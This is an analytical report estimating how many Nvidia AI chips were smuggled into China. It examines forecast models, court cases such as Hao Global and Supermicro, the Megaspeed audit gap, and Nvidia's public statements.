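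His paper with Fist came out three weeks later and estimated that a concerted effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. In 2025 the two authors stated their forecast for 2024 more precisely, as a 50 percent chance of more than 12,500 chips.

That 50 percent applied only if there was a concerted smuggling effort. At the time, the authors thought independent entrepreneurs drove most of the trade, though they expected larger operations to follow. The forecast of 12,500 chips was therefore conditional. Even so, their later median for the same year was about 140,000, 11 times as high, so they came to believe they had greatly underestimated what smugglers could do.

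Both early papers modelled two ways of smuggling chips on a large scale, and Grunewald and Fist used the same two in 2025. In one, many shell companies buy small quantities from distributors. In the other, a few real cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk from Nvidia or server makers and sending some of the chips to China. The forecast for 2025 in the 2023 paper with Aird was 14,000 chips through cloud fronts and 1,500 through shell companies. The 2025 paper's estimate was higher for shell companies than for cloud fronts, mainly because journalists had since found so many small sellers.

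### Estimating the trade of small sellers

Grunewald and Fist estimate small sellers' yearly sales by multiplying the number of sellers by the average number of chips each sells in a month, then by 12. They start from the Wall Street Journal's count of about 70 sellers, which their own search roughly matched. Some of these sellers may have had no real chips to sell or may have run several online shops, while other sellers may never have advertised. They therefore allow for about half or double that number, with a 90% interval from 38 to 150.

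The average volume ranges from 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The appropriate midpoint for such wide ranges is the geometric mean, which is about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month:

75 × 130 × 12 ≈ 118,000 chips a year (with unrounded midpoints)

The number of sellers varies by a factor of four and the volume per seller by a factor of 59, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the volume. The total for 75 sellers depends on it as follows:

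| Chips per seller per month | Basis | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Bottom of the range | 15,000 |
| 36 | "Dozens" a month, taken as three dozen | 33,000 |
| 130 | Midpoint of the range | 118,000 |
| 250 | One order of 200 to 300 chips every month | 226,000 |
| 1,000 | Top of the range | 906,000 |

Grunewald and Fist calculate from the press reports that sellers averaged about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month. They use this average as the bottom of their range because some single orders were for thousands of chips and professional smugglers may have avoided reporters. The midpoint of the range is nearly eight times the average in the reports.

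There is good reason to estimate above the reported average, because a few large sellers can account for most of a market, and later reports about Gate of the Era suggest that this happened in 2025. But the authors acknowledge that journalists are more likely to hear about large orders, so the typical seller probably handles less than the reports suggest. The evidence supports a wide range, but there is much weaker support for centering that range on 130.

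Multiplying the number of sellers by their volumes can also count the same chip more than once if it is resold. The Financial Times reported that distributors sold B200s to data centre suppliers, who presumably sold or rented them to someone else. If two brokers handle the same 300 chips and both describe the deal to a reporter, the estimate counts 600. None of the published ranges explicitly corrects for this.

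### Adding cloud companies that act as fronts

The estimate for cloud fronts has three inputs, and press reports contain little information about any of them. Grunewald and Fist assume that Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam each have about 10 suitable cloud companies, and that no more than a quarter of these companies smuggle chips. This gives a maximum of 10 fronts, and their minimum is one. They do not include Malaysia, although the 2,400-chip order that The Information described went through a data centre there.

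Each front buys between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year. The authors chose the upper limit because orders of around 100,000 chips had attracted press coverage, which a smuggler would want to avoid. A front then sends between 40 and 99 percent of its chips to China. It might keep some because an empty data centre uses suspiciously little power and asks for suspiciously little maintenance. With geometric midpoints for all three ranges, the calculation is:

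3.2 fronts × 31,600 chips × 0.63 ≈ 63,000 chips a year

Grunewald and Fist give a 75 percent probability that smuggling in 2024 went mainly through small sellers, and a 20 percent probability that cloud fronts also operated on a large scale. They give the remaining 5 percent to the possibility that their whole framework is wrong, which they model as random noise across many possible outcomes. So in most simulated years, cloud fronts add no chips, and including them raises the median estimate only from about 118,000 chips to about 140,000.

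The authors gave small sellers a combined 95 percent because press reports were overwhelmingly about them. This is a weak reason, because small sellers have to find customers, which makes them easier for journalists to find than cloud companies with real businesses. Later allegations involve companies diverting tens of thousands of chips each, so 20 percent for cloud fronts was probably too low.

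### The published range

Grunewald and Fist write that the total could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. In its comparison of estimates, Epoch AI lists their median as 136,000, with a 90% interval from 17,000 to 772,000. Elsewhere in the same report, it gives 140,000 and an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. These figures all come from one model, which Grunewald and Fist published as code, and the differences appear to be mostly rounding.

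The ranges for small sellers alone reproduce most of the interval. Epoch AI treats the range for the number of sellers as a 90% interval and the range for volume as a 95% interval. If both inputs follow a lognormal distribution, in which doubling a value is as likely as halving it, combining them gives a 90% interval of about 19,000 to 746,000 chips, very close to the published one.

In the same calculation, knowing that there were exactly 75 sellers would still leave an interval of about 21,000 to 650,000 chips. Knowing instead that the average seller handled 130 chips a month would narrow it to between 59,000 and 235,000. Further counts of shops and online listings would therefore hardly improve the estimate, but a few sellers' complete sales records could improve it a great deal.

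Grunewald and Fist write in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and in another that this is more likely than not. Their model supports only the weaker statement, because its published median and interval imply a probability of about 60 percent that the total was above 100,000.

About a third of the chips in the CNAS model are A100s, so Epoch AI converts the median to 103,000 H100e. China gained about 144,000 H100e from the H20s it bought legally that year, so at the median, smuggling would have added roughly 70 percent as much computing power. At the low end of the interval, 13,000 H100e, it would have added 9 percent as much, and at the high end, 599,000 H100e, more than four times as much. The three largest orders in the press reports add up to about 7 percent of the median number of chips.

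## What prosecutions reveal about quantities

Criminal cases are the best evidence of what individual smugglers did, because investigators can obtain invoices, bank transfers and shipping records that reporters rarely see. They are weaker evidence of how many chips reached China in total, because prosecutors can often show that somebody broke the law without establishing how many chips arrived.

### Complaints, indictments, pleas and verdicts

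An American case usually begins with a complaint (a sworn statement by an investigator) or an indictment from a grand jury. Either one requires only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. Fox (2025) noted in *Criminal Complaint*, an affidavit against the president of a Virginia IT company, that he had left out some of what he knew. A quantity in a complaint can therefore be too low because the investigator omitted some shipments, or too high because an allegation is false.

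Charging documents are more reliable about models and dates than about quantities. Whether a chip needed a licence depends on its model and on when it left the country, so prosecutors have to establish both, but they don't have to count the chips. The law Fox cites also covers attempts and conspiracies, so the total in an indictment can include chips that never left the United States.

A defendant who pleads guilty usually signs a statement of facts. He has little reason to admit to more chips than he shipped, so a quantity in a plea agreement is a fairly safe minimum. But a guilty plea to conspiracy doesn't always establish how many chips the conspiracy involved.

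A guilty verdict means that a jury found the crime proven beyond reasonable doubt, but the crime in a conspiracy is mainly the agreement, so a jury could convict without deciding how many chips reached China. Shipping records shown at trial would be more useful for counting than the verdict. An acquittal would be weak evidence that the chips never reached China, because prosecutors can lose for procedural reasons. In one case reviewed in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the court excluded key evidence.

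### Hao Global and the meaning of "attempted"

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston-area company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The court documents refer to more than 7,000 chips, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

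Most of those chips never reached China. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth but paid only $53 million, and that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth arrived. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips, the number believed to have reached China according to the plea deal.

| What the figure covers | Value | Chips |
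|---|---|---|
| Bought or sought | $160.8 million | more than 7,000 |
| Bought, according to Fox's complaint | at least $60 million | about 2,600 |
| Paid for | $53 million | about 2,300 |
| Reached China | about $50 million | 1,776 |

The chip counts in the two middle rows assume $23,000 per chip, the price implied by the first row. Dividing the $160 million in the press release by that price gives almost exactly the number of chips in the court documents, but four times the number that arrived.

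In May 2025, federal agents in the same investigation seized more than $30 million of equipment from New Jersey warehouses, where workers were replacing Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. At $23,000 each, that would be about 1,300 chips. These chips never left the United States, so they don't belong in any estimate of China's holding. But Fox also described a separate batch, stored by the Virginia company, that eventually left the country. A single complaint can therefore include some chips that should be counted and others that shouldn't.

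### Three smaller American cases

In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people in Florida over exports through Janford Realtor, a company that never did any real estate business. The first two shipments went to China between October 2024 and January 2025. They contained roughly 400 A100s, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s, according to *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*.

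If each supercomputer had eight H100s, the stopped shipments contained 130 chips, a third as many as the completed ones. But the two groups had about the same computing power, 130 H100e for the stopped shipments and 126 for the completed ones, because the completed shipments held A100s, which are much slower. Including the stopped shipments in the estimate would double this case's contribution to China's computing power.

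A much larger case involves Earthmade Computer, a Californian reseller. Its owner, Greg Lui, is charged with smuggling more than $300 million of restricted servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 (Kovar, October 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024.

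The indictment also alleges that Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. If every server had eight chips, that is about $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the machine. At that price, the whole $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips, and the $176 million about 5,000. These estimates assume that all the servers were similar. The price suggests H100s, and if a large share were cheaper A100 servers, there would be more chips but less computing power.

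The number of chips in the case of ALX Solutions, another Californian company, is harder to estimate. Prosecutors charged its two operators in August 2025 with exporting "tens of millions of dollars' worth" of AI chips to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Supermicro between August 2023 and July 2024, according to *2 Charged with $10s of Millions Worth of Nvidia Chips to China*. But a single invoice from 2023 came to $28.5 million, which would be over $140,000 per chip if it had paid for 200 chips.

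Epoch AI lists about 1,600 chips for ALX, equivalent to 200 servers with eight H100s each. At Earthmade's price those servers would cost $56 million, which fits "tens of millions", so 1,600 chips is more credible than 200. The figure still counts only purchases. ALX had declared a customer in Singapore for the $28.5 million order, but an American export control officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived. This is good evidence that the declaration was false, but it doesn't show where the chips went. In June 2026 a federal court in the same district sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The person sentenced was probably one of the two ALX defendants.

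### What the Supermicro indictment ties to China

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, along with Steven Chang, who managed its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, called "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use, and that Company-1 then had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

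In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The shipments in those weeks included B200s and H200s, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. Press reports often describe the case as $2.5 billion in smuggled chips, which is broader than what prosecutors allege.

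The indictment also alleges that Company-1 could not store or use so many servers, and that "most of the servers" it ordered for the defendants went to China. If "most" means more than half by value, at least $1.25 billion of servers reached China, including the $510 million. Epoch AI's simulation therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for this case.

For its table of known cases, Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. This implies an average of $31,250 per chip, or $250,000 for a server with eight. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e and an H100 or H200 as 1, so the average chip in the mix counts as 1.75:

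80,000 × (0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 140,000 H100e

Epoch AI's figure of 141,000 differs only because of rounding. Applying the same price and mix to smaller amounts gives:

| Servers counted as reaching China | Value | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those from April and May 2025 | $510 million | 16,300 | 29,000 |
| Half of Company-1's purchases | $1.25 billion | 40,000 | 70,500 |
| All of Company-1's purchases | $2.5 billion | 80,000 | 141,000 |

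The Supermicro case makes up half of the 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's table. Counting only the $510 million would cut the total for all cases to about 170,000. That is too strict for a best estimate, because prosecutors clearly believe the scheme also sent servers to China outside those three weeks. But $2.5 billion is the most that could have arrived, so it is better as an upper limit than as a central estimate.

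### Prices and models in the Supermicro total

The price of a server is also uncertain. Epoch AI's average of $250,000 is less than Earthmade allegedly paid in 2023 or 2024, before the more expensive B200s were widely available, and B200s make up half of the chips in Epoch AI's mix. If a server with H100s or H200s cost $281,000 and a B200 server cost $489,000, its price in China in mid-2025, then $2.5 billion would buy about 52,000 chips, or 91,000 H100e. This is probably too low, because the $489,000 includes the smugglers' markup and Company-1 bought from the manufacturer. The full $2.5 billion probably bought between 52,000 and 80,000 chips.

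For a given amount of spending, a larger share of B200s means fewer chips but more computing power. If an H100 or H200 cost $25,000 and a B200 cost $37,500, an even mix would average Epoch AI's $31,250. At those prices, $2.5 billion would buy 100,000 of the older chips (100,000 H100e) or 67,000 B200s (167,000 H100e). An even mix would mean that Company-1 spent $1.5 billion on B200s, which Nvidia first shipped in late 2024. That is possible because, according to Epoch AI, prosecutors allege that the scheme grew over time and moved quickly to the newest chips. But most of the money would have to have been spent in 2025.

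The number of chips can also be checked without using prices. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working dummy servers to deceive inspectors, and in August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. If all 2,107 were dummies standing in for real servers with eight chips each, about 16,900 chips were missing, which is close to the 16,300 implied by the $510 million. The match may be a coincidence, since some of the machines could have been real and nobody has shown that the dummies replaced the servers shipped that spring.

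The head of the FBI's New York office said "hundreds of servers" were diverted, which is harder to reconcile with the other figures. Even 999 servers would have to cost over $510,000 each to be worth $510 million. That is more than a B200 server costs on China's unofficial market, so "hundreds" was probably imprecise.

Anyone relying on the August audit would have concluded that 2,107 servers were still in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the defendants moved serial number stickers onto dummy servers before a Commerce Department inspection, so checking labels would not have corrected the count.

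These chips may also appear in other estimates. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of chips were smuggled into China in the three months after April 2025, and its investigation repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that markup, the $510 million of servers would have sold in China for $765 million to $1.02 billion, which is comparable to the Financial Times figure. Nobody knows how much the two overlap, but adding them together could count many of the same chips twice.

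On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a third current defendant, Sam Shao. They allege that the scheme supplied Megaspeed and its customers, among others (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). In April, Epoch AI had concluded that Megaspeed and Company-1 appeared to be different companies, and it counted the chips missing from each separately. The companies may still be different, but Epoch AI could have counted some chips twice.

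Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). He has agreed to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. His plea makes it very likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish that $2.5 billion of servers went to China. Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang and Shao remain fugitives, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*.

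### The cases in Singapore and Taiwan

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving about $390 million of servers. Epoch AI attributes $140 million of this to one defendant, Li Ming, and $250 million to Aperia, a local cloud company whose chief executive has pleaded not guilty. It converts these amounts to 5,600 and 10,000 H100s, respectively, at $25,000 per chip.

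That price is reasonable for a bare H100 but low for one in a server. At Earthmade's price of about $35,000 per chip, the $390 million would buy roughly 11,000 chips instead of 15,600. The fraud charges allege that the men lied to their suppliers about who would use the servers. Prosecutors could prove this without showing that any server reached China, so a conviction would not confirm either number.

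Taiwan's case is smaller, but its charges are more specific. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people with illegally selling B300 servers to Chinese customers. The defendants include Supermicro employees and a senior manager at Nvidia in Taiwan, whom prosecutors called the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The scheme involved 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly entered China. At eight chips per server, those 74 would hold 592 chips, or about 1,500 H100e. Counting all 130 would raise the total by three quarters.

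### Alleged and admitted quantities

None of the quantities in these cases has yet been tested in a trial that reached a verdict, so the "proven" total is zero. The table converts values into chip counts using the prices discussed above.

| Case and date of charges | Alleged quantity | Admitted quantity | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro staff, March 2026 | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1 (up to 80,000 chips), at least $510 million of it sent to China in spring 2025 (about 16,300) | None | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two at large |
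| Hao Global, 2025 | At least $160 million exported or attempted (over 7,000 chips) | 1,776 chips believed to have reached China | Owner and company pleaded guilty |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | 400 A100s sent; about 130 faster chips stopped | None | Charged |
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars (about 1,600 chips) | None | Charged; probably one defendant sentenced |
| Earthmade, September 2026 | Over $300 million (about 8,500 chips) | None | Owner arrested |
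| Li Ming and Aperia, February 2025 | $390 million (11,000 to 15,600 chips) | None | Aperia's chief executive pleaded not guilty |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | 130 servers (1,040 chips), 74 of them sent to China (592) | None | Charged |

A strict count would include only the chips that prosecutors specifically allege went to China: $510 million in the Supermicro case, 1,776 chips in the Hao Global case and 74 servers in the Taiwan case. It would leave out the Singapore case. The total is about 29,000 chips, or 42,000 H100e. Hsu's plea covers only about 4 percent of that computing power.

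Epoch AI's total is nearly seven times the strict total, mainly because it includes all of Company-1's purchases and 111,000 H100e for Megaspeed. It also includes several deals known only from press reports. The strict total better reflects the quantities prosecutors have specified, but it is almost certainly a poor estimate of smuggling because it counts no diversion by Company-1 outside three weeks of 2025.

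### Late cases and missing cases

Prosecutors usually reveal smuggling long after it happens. Earthmade's alleged shipments ended in 2024, at least 21 months before Lui's arrest became public. The gap was about ten months for both the Supermicro servers shipped in spring 2025 and the Janford shipments. Hsu pleaded guilty two months before the Justice Department announced it, so a case can stay secret even after a guilty plea.

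At any given time, the number of public cases understates recent smuggling. By December 2026, few of the schemes that operated during the year would be public, even if investigators already knew about them. A chart of smuggling by alleged shipment date would appear to show a sharp fall in 2026, but much of that fall could disappear as new indictments arrive.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's table. Big orders attract inspections and leave more bank records, so investigators are more likely to find them. Several of the smaller schemes were careless. Hao Global, for example, had been inactive for a decade before it started buying chips, and it used a vacant office and a fake address. A mid-sized company with real customers and a working data centre could have sent some of its chips to China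 with much less risk of being noticed.

It is unclear how much this selection distorts the total. Cases against a few huge schemes could cover much of the trade if those schemes account for most of the chips, even though hundreds of small sellers escape, but the cases could miss nearly everything if most of the chips go through careful mid-sized companies. The average size of the known schemes doesn't show which is the case, because a scheme's size affects its chance of being caught.

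Many of the cases also involve Supermicro. It sold to ALX, its employees are among the defendants in Taiwan, and it probably made the servers in another American case, about shipments through Thailand, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Smugglers may have preferred its servers, but investigators who have one company's sales records can also find its other suspicious customers more easily, which would make diversion through Dell or Asus look rarer than it is. The Financial Times found servers from both Dell and Asus on the unofficial market.

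Cases that became public after Epoch AI compiled its table in April 2026 give some idea of what such a count misses. If the 8,500 chips in the Earthmade indictment were all H100s, they would raise the table's total by only about 3 percent. But without Supermicro and Megaspeed, the table contains about 28,000 H100e, and the Earthmade chips would raise that smaller total by 30 percent.

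## Megaspeed and the search for missing chips

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under US investigation, is the subject of the only large smuggling case in which outsiders can compare a company's chip purchases with a physical count. Import records show that it had brought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips into Southeast Asia by November 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites late that year, it located about 86,000. Nvidia has since said it found substantially all of the others, but hasn't said how many.

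### A cloud company with 136,000 chips

Megaspeed was formerly 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. In November 2023 its owner sold it to a shell company belonging to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, Thairath Online reported. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, but by November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

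Megaspeed's stated business explains some of this growth. It puts Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rents them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. A server rental company has a legitimate reason to buy many chips, so the purchases alone are not evidence of smuggling.

Bloomberg took the import figures from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the firm Big Trade Data, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data stoking China diversion concerns*. Unlike national customs totals, records of individual shipments let a researcher count the servers one importer brought in.

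The imports cost about $34,000 per chip on average, and more than half were Blackwells. If exactly half were Blackwells and the rest were as fast as an H100, the 136,000 chips would equal 238,000 H100e, more than the 224,000 H100e China gained from all the H20s it bought legally.

The total is a minimum because it leaves out other countries and any imports other companies made for Megaspeed under their own names. It could also be slightly too high if a server that moved from Indonesia to Malaysia appears in both countries' records. Senators Wyden and Warren put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly $12 billion for a period ending in June 2025. At $34,000 per chip, that would be about 350,000 chips. It is unclear why their figure is so much higher than the value of the imports.

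### The gap in the audit

Nvidia carried out the audit at the US government's request. It catalogued "servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs", according to a Bloomberg article that Epoch AI quotes. The wording suggests that Nvidia counted machines and multiplied by the number of chips each one should contain.

136,000 imported − 86,000 located = 50,000 chips

The missing chips were 37 percent of Megaspeed's known imports. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of them were Blackwells, because most of the missing hardware seems to be from that generation. On that assumption, it estimates the missing chips at 111,000 H100e. If only half were Blackwells, the total would be 87,500 H100e.

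Timing may explain part of the gap. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, in November 2025, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Nvidia was telling Bloomberg the results of its checks by the middle of that month. If the 136,000 includes the GB300s and they arrived after Nvidia's visits, they explain about a third of the gap and leave about 32,000 chips missing. Other chips could have been in storage or under repair, or Megaspeed could have sold them to a company outside China.

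Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told US officials its hardware partners sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually did. It is unclear whether these are the same 50,000 chips. If they are, Nvidia may have compared the 86,000 chips it found with an incomplete purchase list of about 86,000. That would explain how it could tell Bloomberg in mid-November that everything was where it should be, even if thousands of chips were missing.

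The list could plausibly be incomplete because Megaspeed bought many of its servers through an intermediary. That intermediary was Aivres Systems, an American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Epoch AI notes reporting that Megaspeed also bought directly from Nvidia. To account for the servers sold through Aivres, Nvidia would have needed Aivres's sales records as well as its own.

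### The dispute over the other 50,000

In December 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips. In November 2026 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one". Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling chips.

Nvidia could locate "substantially all" of the 136,000 chips and still leave thousands missing. Many people would use that phrase for 95 percent, which would leave 6,800 missing, nearly four times the number that reached China in the Hao Global case.

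Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment. If the 86,000 chips were spread evenly across the eight operators, excluding those two would raise the number missing by 21,500, to 71,500. The discrepancy could be innocent, because the operators might know their tenant as Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary that runs facilities in Malaysia and Indonesia, or Megaspeed might have moved the servers after Nvidia's visit.

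Nvidia had an interest in the result of its own count, because a confirmed diversion of its chips would strengthen the case for tighter controls on its sales. In November 2026, Jensen Huang admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. He left as chief executive on 12 November and returned on 23 November, according to a list of job changes shown alongside *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence he broke the law. The relationship is a good reason to want the figures behind Nvidia's count, though it does not show that the count was wrong.

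The December 2026 indictment in the Supermicro case makes it more likely that Megaspeed sent some chips to China. Prosecutors allege that Sam Shao financed purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed, helped coordinate their shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide whom the orders were for. *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), an Associated Press article republished by Broadband Breakfast, calls this the Trump administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling.

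Shao's servers may not be among the missing 50,000 chips. If his companies were the named buyers, a search of customs records for Megaspeed's imports could have missed them. So 50,000 is a reasonable upper limit only for the chips that went from Megaspeed's recorded stock to China, and that number could be zero. The limit doesn't cover any other chips Megaspeed may have helped to smuggle.

### What a convincing count would publish

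Nvidia could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many chips of each model Megaspeed bought and where they were on a particular date. The purchases would have to include those from Aivres and any other server makers. The count would separate running chips from those in storage, under repair or sold to someone else. It might show, for example, 136,000 chips bought, 112,000 running, 20,000 in storage and 1,000 under repair, which would leave 3,000 missing. Nvidia could publish these totals without naming the data centres.

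The date matters because servers are easy to move. If inspectors visit one site on Monday and another on Friday, a company could truck 1,000 servers from the first to the second and have them counted twice. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting every site at once or by recording serial numbers. They should read the numbers electronically from working chips, because the Supermicro defendants allegedly moved serial number stickers onto dummy servers.

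Export records would be a useful check on chips that Megaspeed said it had sold or moved. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. At $34,000 per chip, that is only about 400 chips, but it shows that researchers can trace some shipments to China.

US investigators may already have some of the necessary records. The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026), and an inspection in Malaysia late that year increased its concerns. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents on the case. Commerce later stopped its inquiry and the Justice Department took over, according to a New York Times report summarized in Stanciuc's *Commerce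 halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026).

The Justice Department has since sent Nvidia subpoenas about both Megaspeed and Supermicro, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*. Prosecutors can use them to obtain Nvidia's unpublished sales records, though outsiders may not see those records until a trial.

A new physical count would be harder now than in 2025. Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant, so many of the servers may have moved.

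### The report of 240,000 chips

In November 2026 The Information published a much larger figure, reporting that Alice Huang had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald attributes this to two people who know Huang.

Two anonymous sources are weak support for a number as large as 240,000 chips, and someone may have calculated that number from the $7.5 billion value. Dividing $7.5 billion by 240,000 gives $31,250 per chip, exactly the average price Epoch AI used when it converted the $2.5 billion Supermicro case into 80,000 chips. The match may be a coincidence between round numbers. But if the chip count was calculated from the dollar value, its accuracy depends on the assumed price.

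It is also unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed bought. If Nvidia's count of 86,000 is right, at most 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 recorded imports could have gone to China by the time of the audit. The other 190,000 or more would have come from other companies' purchases, or from Megaspeed purchases missing from the import records. Supermicro's sales to Company-1 could account for up to 80,000 of these, leaving at least 110,000 unaccounted for.

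If the account is true, and the shipments took place by the end of 2025, a single network moved about half as many chips as Epoch AI's median for all smuggling:

| Quantity, through 2025 | Chips |
|---|---|
| All cases in Epoch AI's table | about 157,000 |
| Low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for all smuggling | 211,000 |
| The Information's figure for one network | about 240,000 |
| ChinaTalk's median for all smuggling | 378,000 |
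| Epoch AI's median for all smuggling | 466,000 |

The low end of Epoch AI's interval would then be too low, even if nobody else had smuggled anything. The median might not have to rise, because Epoch AI already assumes that most smuggling is undetected, and the 240,000 chips could be part of that undetected smuggling.

The account would also be further evidence that Grunewald and Fist gave too little weight to large operations in their estimate for 2024.

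The 240,000 chips would equal 240,000 H100e if all were H100s or H200s, and about 600,000 H100e if all were B200s. At the higher figure, this network alone would nearly match Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e for all smuggling. Until someone publishes supporting documents or a prosecutor alleges a similar quantity, the 240,000 figure is better treated as a possible scenario than counted as a known case.

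### Nvidia's statements and what was known

In May 2025 Huang said that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion to China. By then Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The Information had reported in December 2024 that Nvidia had asked Dell and Supermicro to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). There was clearly some evidence of diversion, though Nvidia may not have had proof that any chip had reached China.

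| Date | Nvidia's position | What was public by then |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | No evidence of diversion | The Singapore charges, and reports of customer audits |
| November 2025 | Checks found Megaspeed's chips where they should be | An active US inquiry into Megaspeed |
| December 2025 | Further visits found the missing hardware | The gap of 50,000 chips, and a guilty plea in the Hao Global case |
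| October 2026 | Smuggling is "a drop in the bucket" | Charges that at least $510 million of Supermicro servers went to China |
| November 2026 | Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips | Within days, two of the eight operators denied having any |

Nvidia now says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after Huang's first statement. The US authorities give the same date, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But in November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and had been told no. Both statements can be true, though anyone who read only the second would have assumed that Nvidia was still supplying the company.

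The date of the ban is also a poor cut-off for counting chips, because Megaspeed imported the 17,544 GB300s five months later. They may have come from a server maker that already had them in stock.

The "drop in the bucket" description is defensible if smuggled chips are compared with Nvidia's worldwide sales. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which would be roughly a third of China's. Nvidia's statements, even where accurate, are therefore a poor guide to how much smuggled chips matter to China.

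### Rented abroad or shipped to China

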